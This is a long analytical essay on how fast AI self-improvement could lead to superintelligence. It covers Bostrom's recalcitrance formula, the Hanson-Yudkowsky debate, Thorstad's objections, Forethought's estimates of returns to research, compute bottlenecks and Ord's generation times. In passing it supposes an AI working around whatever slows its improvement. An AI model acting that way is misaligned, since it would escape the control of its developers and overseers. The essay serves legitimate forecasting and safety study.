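The formula is *dI/dt* = *O/R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power, *R* is recalcitrance, and *dI/dt* is the intelligence gained per unit of time. If the AI is past the crossover, does all the work itself, and works in proportion to its intelligence, then *O* = *I*.

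If recalcitrance stays constant at 1, then dI/dt = I and growth is exponential. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units. Barrat's Busy Child grows exponentially, gaining 3 percent every twelve minutes.

If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I × I = I². Starting from I = 1 at t = 0, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. It grows without bound as t approaches 1, though a real machine would reach physical limits first. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time. Mathematicians call such a curve hyperbolic and the point where it becomes infinite a singularity.

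If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, so that R = I, then dI/dt = 1 and the AI's intelligence grows at a constant rate. The AI still puts all of its growing intelligence into improving itself, but each gain becomes harder in the same proportion.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
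| Constant | dI/dt = I | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = √I | 0.83 | 4.3 | 61 |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = 1/I | 1.5 | 49.5 | About 500,000 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at the beginning, since the first doubling takes between 0.5 and 1.5 units of time in every row. But the time intelligence takes to grow a thousandfold differs by a factor of 500,000 between the fastest and slowest rows.

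Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a slightly more general version of the fourth row to argue against Bostrom. In his model, effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, so growth approaches a constant rate and there is no explosion. He also claims, wrongly, that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that developers often make the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. But Bostrom's two mathematical examples don't include this effect.

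Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must eventually rise for prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. An AI can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get better data from the outside world. These limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far above human ability they are, and an AI could become superintelligent long before reaching them.

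Exponential growth isn't necessarily explosive. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. The times in the table are in arbitrary units, and under the formula a unit could be a day or a decade. Bostrom thinks doublings could take seconds in some scenarios if the AI only had to change its own software, and longer if it had to build computers.

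### The example in the book

Bostrom does put a unit of time into his main worked example, where the people improving the AI supply a constant effort *c* and its capacity doubles every 18 months. He takes this rate from software progress and Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power per dollar to double about every 18 months. Recalcitrance therefore falls as 1/I. This assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because the formula counts gains in absolute units. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 is a thousand times as large a gain as going from 1 to 2, so if the two doublings take equal effort, each unit of the larger gain takes a thousandth as much.

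At the crossover the AI's own effort equals *c*, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The AI is ten times as capable about fifteen and a half months after the crossover, a hundred times as capable just over two months later, and a thousand times as capable about a week after that. The curve becomes infinite at 18 months. Without the outside effort, the equation would be dI/dt = I², and the curve would take about 26 months to become infinite.

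In this calculation, the time from the crossover to the singularity always equals the system's earlier doubling time, which here is 18 months. With *t* in months since the crossover, the solution is I/(c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18). The left side approaches 1 as intelligence grows, and the right side reaches 1 when t = 18. If the system had been doubling every ten years, the singularity would come ten years after the crossover.

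Recalcitrance matters even more than the starting rate. If recalcitrance stays at its level at the crossover instead of continuing to fall, and the AI starts from the same conditions, including the same rate of improvement, it takes more than 13 years to become a thousand times as capable. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, that takes more than 2,100 years. Observers at the crossover couldn't tell from the AI's rate of improvement which of these paths it would follow.

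Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration, and even his version, at 18 months, is a moderate takeoff on his own scale, not a fast one. He draws the modest conclusion that feedback after the crossover tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That conclusion follows, but it is much weaker than his view that a slow takeoff is improbable.

### One project against the rest of the world

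Bostrom's equations describe a single system that eventually outgrows all the people and companies around it. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University doubts that this could happen. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008 and later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asks what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

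The engineer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood computers better than almost anyone and had a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had seen a modern computer. Better tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

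Hanson expects AI to develop the same way. When companies copy one another's ideas, share technical standards and buy from one another, an advance at one soon helps the rest. He thinks this is why farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations, such as the form of life that seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's results didn't feed back strongly enough into the work. He cares most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018, ten years after he wrote the post. He thinks neither would change the pace of chip design nearly as much as it changed the engineers' computing power, because people do most of the thinking.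 If an AI designed the chips it ran on, faster chips would also speed up the designer.

That is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't show that one AI project would leave the others behind, because rival companies would have AI designers too. Hanson said he couldn't see why an AI would gain a bigger advantage than a team of people with tools. So far the leading companies have stayed close together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached Olympiad gold in the same month. But people were still doing most of the research then, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AIs do most of it.

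A better answer to Hanson is that acceleration makes small leads larger. Bostrom describes two projects that each need nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one is six months ahead, it finishes three months before the other reaches the crossover. This answer works only if the follower can't copy or buy what the leader discovers in the meantime, so it still depends on how well companies can keep secrets.

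The debate was mostly about whether one project would pull ahead, and much less about whether change would be fast. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson has predicted a future in which the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. People might struggle to keep up with that growth even if thousands of companies shared it equally.

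### Yudkowsky's reactor

Yudkowsky wrote the 2013 paper because nobody had modeled Good's intelligence explosion mathematically. He wants to know how much more an AI can gain if it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent and then does the same again. He calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment."

He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006 by pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. The radiation then doubled every two minutes, and it had risen more than 16,000-fold when they shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

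The reaction was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. So the pace depends on both how long each round takes and how much it yields.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units. If it reinvests them, the total gain rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
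- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, roughly as Hanson expects, and no single system does more than a tiny share of the research.
- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** An AI rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware and improves enormously before it needs to build any new factories.

He thinks the explosion is more likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so each substantial gain doesn't seem to have required exponentially more evolutionary effort. He also points out that all human progress since farming began has come from people who couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do both.

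The second point is the stronger one. He calls his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution searches for improvements so differently from an engineer that its results are weak evidence of how hard those improvements would be for an engineer to find. The reactor example also leaves out the main worry about recalcitrance, which is that an AI's returns could shrink as it used up its best ideas. The reactor's *k* stayed the same while it ran. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the reactor as an analogy, and he adds a difference that favors the AI. Unlike uranium bricks, which don't try to push the rod back out, an AI could look for ways around whatever was slowing it down.

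He presents this as an open problem and asks each side to write down its assumed returns as curves, so that others can check them against history.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect its intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's.

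Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. The usual reply, from Yudkowsky, is that no earlier process of growth involved a mind able to redesign itself. This makes the lack of precedents weaker evidence against the claim, but it doesn't provide the evidence Thorstad asks for.

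Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the remaining fish are deeper and harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chip companies kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing the research effort behind each doubling eighteenfold. Bostrom assumes constant effort in his example, and Thorstad concludes that he misreads history.

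He is right about the history, but Bostrom's example still leads to an explosion after the correction. Chips doubled about 21 times over those years, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. Suppose AI systems did all the research and each doubling of chip power doubled the number of AI researchers. Each doubling would then take 57 percent as long as the last, because twice as many researchers would face a task only 14 percent larger. All the doublings together would take only about 2.3 times as long as the first. Growth would be merely exponential if the effort needed doubled each time.

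Economists are having a similar argument about explosive growth in general. *the limits to explosive growth*, published by the Washington think tank FAI, calls the sharp fall in research productivity a basic fact that seriously weakens such forecasts. It also quotes the reply from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore settles the matter only if it shows that the difficulty is growing faster than the number of researchers.

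The calculation about chips assumes that doubling computing power doubles useful research, which Thorstad also disputes. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

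Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. Suppose that chess programs gain 40 points a year. Their rating rises in a straight line, but their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every ten years. Neither scale measures how much AI research a system could do, which is what the feedback depends on.

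Thorstad's remaining objections are bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A simulation in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a similar result. Its agents choose hypotheses to test, and the more intelligent ones choose better but test no faster. An agent that deliberately picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. Even an agent that always picked the best one needed 902 units of time with physical tests, and 9.4 with digital tests that were a hundred times faster.

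Luuk's ceiling follows partly from how he defines intelligence, since no agent can choose well more than 100 percent of the time. The delay from waiting for tests doesn't depend on that definition, but AI research is mostly digital, and a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one. Physical limits are an even weaker objection to a takeoff, because everyone in the debate agrees that they exist, and growth only has to last until AI is superintelligent.

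Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not be much of an obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. They are a much bigger obstacle to growth across many orders of magnitude. His objections are therefore strongest against the infinite curves and the idea of machines millions of times more intelligent than people. They are much weaker against the idea of an AI well above the best human researchers, which might be all that the books' warnings require.

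### A forecast or a restatement?

*Superintelligence 6* describes the formula as "true by definition", which is hard to dispute. Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. Bostrom points out that people could calculate it from the effort put into a system and the system's rate of improvement, but then they would already know the rate. A takeoff of any length fits the equation, given the right values for recalcitrance.

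His prediction comes from assumptions he adds to the formula. The guide lists several that he doesn't state, including that recalcitrance won't rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. It describes another as the most controversial: if AI is improving quickly before the crossover, then either its growth will become explosive or the crossover must be close. His conclusion also depends on recalcitrance falling around human level and then staying low. His chapter gives some reasons why it might fall for a while, but hardly any why it should stay low after that.

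So the formula replaces the question of how fast a takeoff would be with a more useful one, which is whether each improvement adds more to the AI's research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement. To answer it, researchers need something they can measure in place of "intelligence". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* looks at software efficiency and examines whether AI that had fully automated AI research could keep speeding up its own progress without more chips.

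## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Economists and AI researchers have since replaced Bostrom's ratio with models of software efficiency. Software efficiency doubles when better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AIs that do research of the same quality, so using this measure doesn't require quantifying the AIs' intelligence.

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, measures the difficulty of further progress with a single number, the *returns to software research*, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort since the field began doubles. If efficiency rises fourfold over that period, r is 2, and if it rises by only 41 percent, r is one half. A gain in ability also counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's research output as running twice as many copies would.

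### The threshold at r = 1

Forethought explains the feedback with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, those doublings take about six weeks and five weeks. If the pattern continues, the endless series of doublings fits into eight months. As in the earlier calculation about chips, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

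To put this in terms of r, let software efficiency be A = R^r, where R is cumulative research effort. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Once AI does all the research, twice as many researchers share that work, which gives

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this ratio is also 1 and growth is exponential. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is constant when r is 1, falling when r is above 1, and rising when r is below 1.

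Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 2.7 months and the third 2.4. The total time stays below 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8909), or about 27.5 months, however many doublings there are. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months, the third takes 4.2, and the total grows without limit.

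| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32-fold | Time to about 1,000-fold | Time to about a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.8 years | 256 years | About 260,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months | 6 years | 41 years |
| 1 | 1 | 15 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.4 months | 9.9 months | 10.2 months |

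All these times scale with the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took one month instead of three, the r = 1.2 curve would become infinite after about nine months.

The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice, they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". If doubling the workforce sped up research by only 41 percent, and r was still 1.2, the 27 months would become about 53. Duplication slows an explosion, but on its own it doesn't change the threshold, because r already reflects it.

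An r slightly above 1 is enough to support a book's claim of a takeoff lasting months, or a year or two, but not one lasting days. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes three months, a doubling still takes about a day after efficiency has risen half a trillionfold. Days become plausible only with much higher returns. Forethought works through a case that corresponds to r = 3, in which the first four doublings take a month, 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If that pattern continues, the whole series lasts 81 days, and all gains beyond 256-fold come in the last two. Someone who noticed the process only at the end would see a takeoff of days, though it had been under way for more than two months.

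### What Forethought estimates

The definition of r applies to human researchers too, so people can estimate it before AI takes over the work. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much training data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

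Forethought also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year over several decades, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be around 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

It then makes two adjustments, one up and one down. The historical figures mostly measure training efficiency and leave out gains from fine-tuning, from tools built around a model and from new abilities. With these gains included, Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. But computing power grew quickly over the years these figures cover, and it may have made many of the discoveries possible by letting researchers run more and larger experiments. With hardware held constant, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and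 2.

In the table above, that range includes both ten months and 256 years for a thousandfold gain. The adjustments, which are judgments, affect the result more than the measurements do. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it, which is about as strong a conclusion as such a range can support.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a similar view of the numbers in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put a lot of probability above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. They also find big problems with the data, since nobody has good measures of research inputs or the resulting progress.

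Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up doesn't depend on r, because the speed-up would happen before any feedback had time to build up. When Forethought was writing, in early 2025, software efficiency was doubling about every six months. That figure is a compromise between roughly eight months for training and under four for the price of running a model. A company with enough chips to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at the time, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy could do a top researcher's work, Forethought thinks the doubling time might fall to a month or two, which would make progress three to six times as fast as before.

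The first AI able to do all the research might need much more computing power to run, though. If it needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects efficiency gains to reduce the computing needed soon afterward, so this is more likely to delay the speed-up than prevent it.

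Progress that is slowing down can still be fast at first. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would be about 32 times as efficient after 300 days. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of recent progress, including the growth in hardware. But this time the AI would start out able to do all of its developers' research. So if superintelligence is only a few doublings away, takeoff might take only months even if r is below 1.

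### How a shortage of computing power caps the gain

AI research needs computers to test ideas as well as people or AIs to think of them. If a company gets a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them may spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. This compute bottleneck is the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

Economists describe it with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Inputs are complements if having more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with bakers and ovens. One function for complements, with labor and compute weighted equally, is

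research output = 1 ÷ (0.5/compute + 0.5/labor)

With one unit each of labor and compute, output is 1. With ten times as much labor and the same compute, output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. A hundred times as much labor gives 1.98, and no amount of labor raises output above 2 unless the company also buys more chips.

How severe this is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. The function above has σ = 0.5. Below 1 the inputs are complements and fixed compute puts a ceiling on output, while at 1 or higher there is no ceiling. With equal weights and fixed compute, the gains are:

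| Research labor | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| A million times as much | 2.0 | 1,000 | About 250,000 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the threshold depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, and with equal weights r would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually set off an explosion without any AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

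Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, and they measured how much research compute per employee rose as its relative price fell. A large shift toward compute would mean that the two inputs are fairly easy to substitute for each other. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes and leaves an explosion possible.

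Then they changed one assumption and got an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help at all without more experiments.

The difference comes from how each version defines an experiment. In the first, researchers need computing power, and a unit of it is as useful in 2024 as in 2014. In the second, they need experiments close in size to the leading models of the day. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with more people.

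Whether better software relieves the bottleneck depends on the same choice. Forethought points out that efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if researchers can still learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models near the frontier, better algorithms don't let them run more tests, because companies use the same improvements to make the frontier models more powerful.

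Researchers can avoid some large experiments by extrapolating from smaller ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AIs doing research were no better at extrapolating than people, it would let research start from a higher level but wouldn't remove the limit on its progress. To remove that limit, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating or find kinds of research that need fewer large experiments.

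Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and filled in many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction stayed constant, using the wrong one would not affect the estimates, but if it changed a lot, both could be wrong, especially the second. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 has 90 percent of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with a third. Whitfill and Wu's alternative way of calculating compute prices also lowers the first estimate across the threshold, to 0.89.

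If the second version is right, software improvements alone can't produce a takeoff in days, as the books describe, and most stories in which one group of AIs in one data center improves itself to superintelligence couldn't happen either. A takeoff over months might still be possible, because the maximum speed-up depends on how much weight compute has in the function. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the function allows a tenfold speed-up.

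### The length of each turn

In models like the one behind the table of r, improvement is continuous, so each discovery immediately helps with the next. In practice, a discovery about training helps only after developers have trained a new model with it, and the longest phase of training for the most powerful models takes months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this delay greatly affects the mathematics. He calls the time for one full turn of the loop the *generation time*.

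Ord's main result concerns curves that become infinite at a definite date, as the r = 1.2 curve does after 27 and a half months. He proves that this happens exactly when the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit from turn to turn. The first condition is needed because AI would have to complete infinitely many turns before that date. If each turn took at least a week, AI could complete only a finite number by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, its ability would still be finite, however large the gains.

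The first condition requires generation times to approach zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so ability can't become infinite in a finite time, even if each generation multiplies it by an astronomical number. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and ability becomes infinite even if each one adds only one unit.

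Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process of the second kind in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Since they run on those computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends on each doubling taking half as long as the last, which real chip factories could not sustain for long.

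Forethought's answer to the problem of training time uses the same idea. If developers make training 30 times as efficient, they can use part of the gain to make the next training run a third as long and the rest to make the model ten times larger. By repeating this, they could make each run shorter than the last. Ord doubts that anyone could bring the time arbitrarily close to zero, but Forethought's argument for a large speed-up doesn't depend on that.

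In the r = 1.2 case, growth is slower if discoveries take effect only when a new model is ready. If each new model takes three months, software is about 780 times as efficient after 27 months as at the start, just before the continuous curve becomes infinite. It passes a thousandfold gain after 30 months, compared with 19 on the continuous curve, and a millionfold gain after 42 months, compared with 25. If each new model takes one month, the millionfold gain comes after 31 months.

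The fixed generation time removes the infinity and adds up to a year and a half, but progress still accelerates enormously. The example may still be too generous, because each new model has to be a larger improvement than the last. By the fourteenth generation, a single new model is more than seven times as efficient as the one before it. Ord finds it quite plausible that each turn of the loop would add a constant proportion instead. Progress would then speed up while developers were shortening the loop, continue at a steady exponential rate once they couldn't shorten it more, and finally level off. If each turn took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold a year during the steady phase.

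Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a fixed date. In one such pattern, ability squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "Singularity", does not expect one in the mathematical sense. Ord notes that he preferred a formula with this kind of growth because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

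Generation time, the length of each round of improvement, bears most directly on the books' claims that a takeoff could happen within days. A takeoff must last at least as long as all its rounds combined. Barrat's Busy Child improves itself about every twelve minutes, but a takeoff that needed just ten rounds of a month each would last ten months. Ord points out that a round of improvement in AI research can take decades for a new method of making chips, months for better training, or seconds for the supporting software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Only the quickest rounds can be completed in a weekend, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

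Anyone who expects a takeoff lasting only days therefore has to explain how an AI could make itself much more capable without a long training run. Forethought mentions that AIs might modify parts of existing systems directly or switch to a kind of AI that needs little training. Nobody can rule out either possibility, but both would be new ways of doing AI research, and the estimates of r are based on current methods.

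The result is less reassuring about what could happen within months. Research that ran at a constant ten times human speed would make a decade of progress every year, and Ord warns that even this could be dangerous.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Forethought's threshold applies to AI that has taken over all the research. Until then, people still do part of the work, and AI's contribution has to be larger for the loop to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues derived a condition that also covers this earlier period. When it holds, progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

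Their condition concerns a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the research effort produces better algorithms. For each step, they take the percentage by which the result rises when the input rises by 1 percent, and they multiply the three numbers. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress would gradually slow without more people and chips. Good's "unquestionably" therefore looks too strong, since any of the three steps could be weak enough to bring the product below 1.

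To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 6.5 points. They assume research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1, which is Forethought's threshold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point.

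They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Between early 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, and the middle of 2026, the score of its best models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers had gained little measurable benefit from AI at the start of that period, but later said in a survey that it was making them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, 6.5 points would raise research effort only about 1.8-fold.

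Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure would be even lower. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent a point. But they also say the return has been rising, which an average can hide. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

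The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent a point, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. The result is best read as an early measurement of a quantity that may be anywhere from half to twice the threshold. The measurement depends mostly on data that only the AI companies have, such as how much computing power they spend on running AI researchers.

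A loop that passed the test might pass it only temporarily. If AI could improve only one of two equally expensive stages of training, it could at most halve the cost, and progress would then stall until AI could work on the other stage. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and a few months of fast progress would be weak evidence that progress would stay that fast all the way to superintelligence. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, since measurements over a limited range can't show how a curve will continue beyond it.

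The acceleration might also be narrow. To improve algorithms, AI mainly needs skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It could become far better than people at these while improving much more slowly at work that a computer can't check. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The result would be a fast takeoff in AI research without a superintelligence in the books' sense, unless the narrow system discovered how to learn the other skills. They give the example of the system discovering an algorithm that learns from very little data while in use.

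Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which the company can spend on extra chips that a software-only explosion would lack. This makes continued acceleration more likely, but companies still have to order the chips, build data centers and connect them to power. The loop therefore supports a takeoff of years, and perhaps one of many months, but it doesn't make a takeoff of days more likely.

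### Three to five years of progress in one

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who has criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects a massive acceleration but a smaller explosion than some others do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10 to 20 percent and says he could easily change his mind.

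His best guess is somewhat like Forethought's case of a fast start with r below 1. At the current rate of one doubling every six months, three to five years of software progress would be six to ten doublings, or a gain of 64 to about 1,000 times. Current progress also comes from growth in hardware, so software alone would have to improve by more than this to match three to five years of overall progress.

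How long a takeoff this implies depends on how far away superintelligence is. Suppose it is ten years of progress at today's pace beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. At three to five times that pace, getting there would take between two years and three years and four months. At ten times the pace, it would take one year. Getting there in two days would require progress more than 1,800 times as fast as today's. Someone with MacAskill's views can therefore take a takeoff of about a year very seriously without believing in one that takes two days.

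Nobody knows whether ten years is the right distance, and the models can't be used to work it out because they measure progress in doublings of efficiency. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold gain might mean a thousand times as many researchers, all about as good as today's best. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make the AIs more intelligent, and would presumably do both. That still doesn't establish how many doublings separate an automated researcher from an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost everything.

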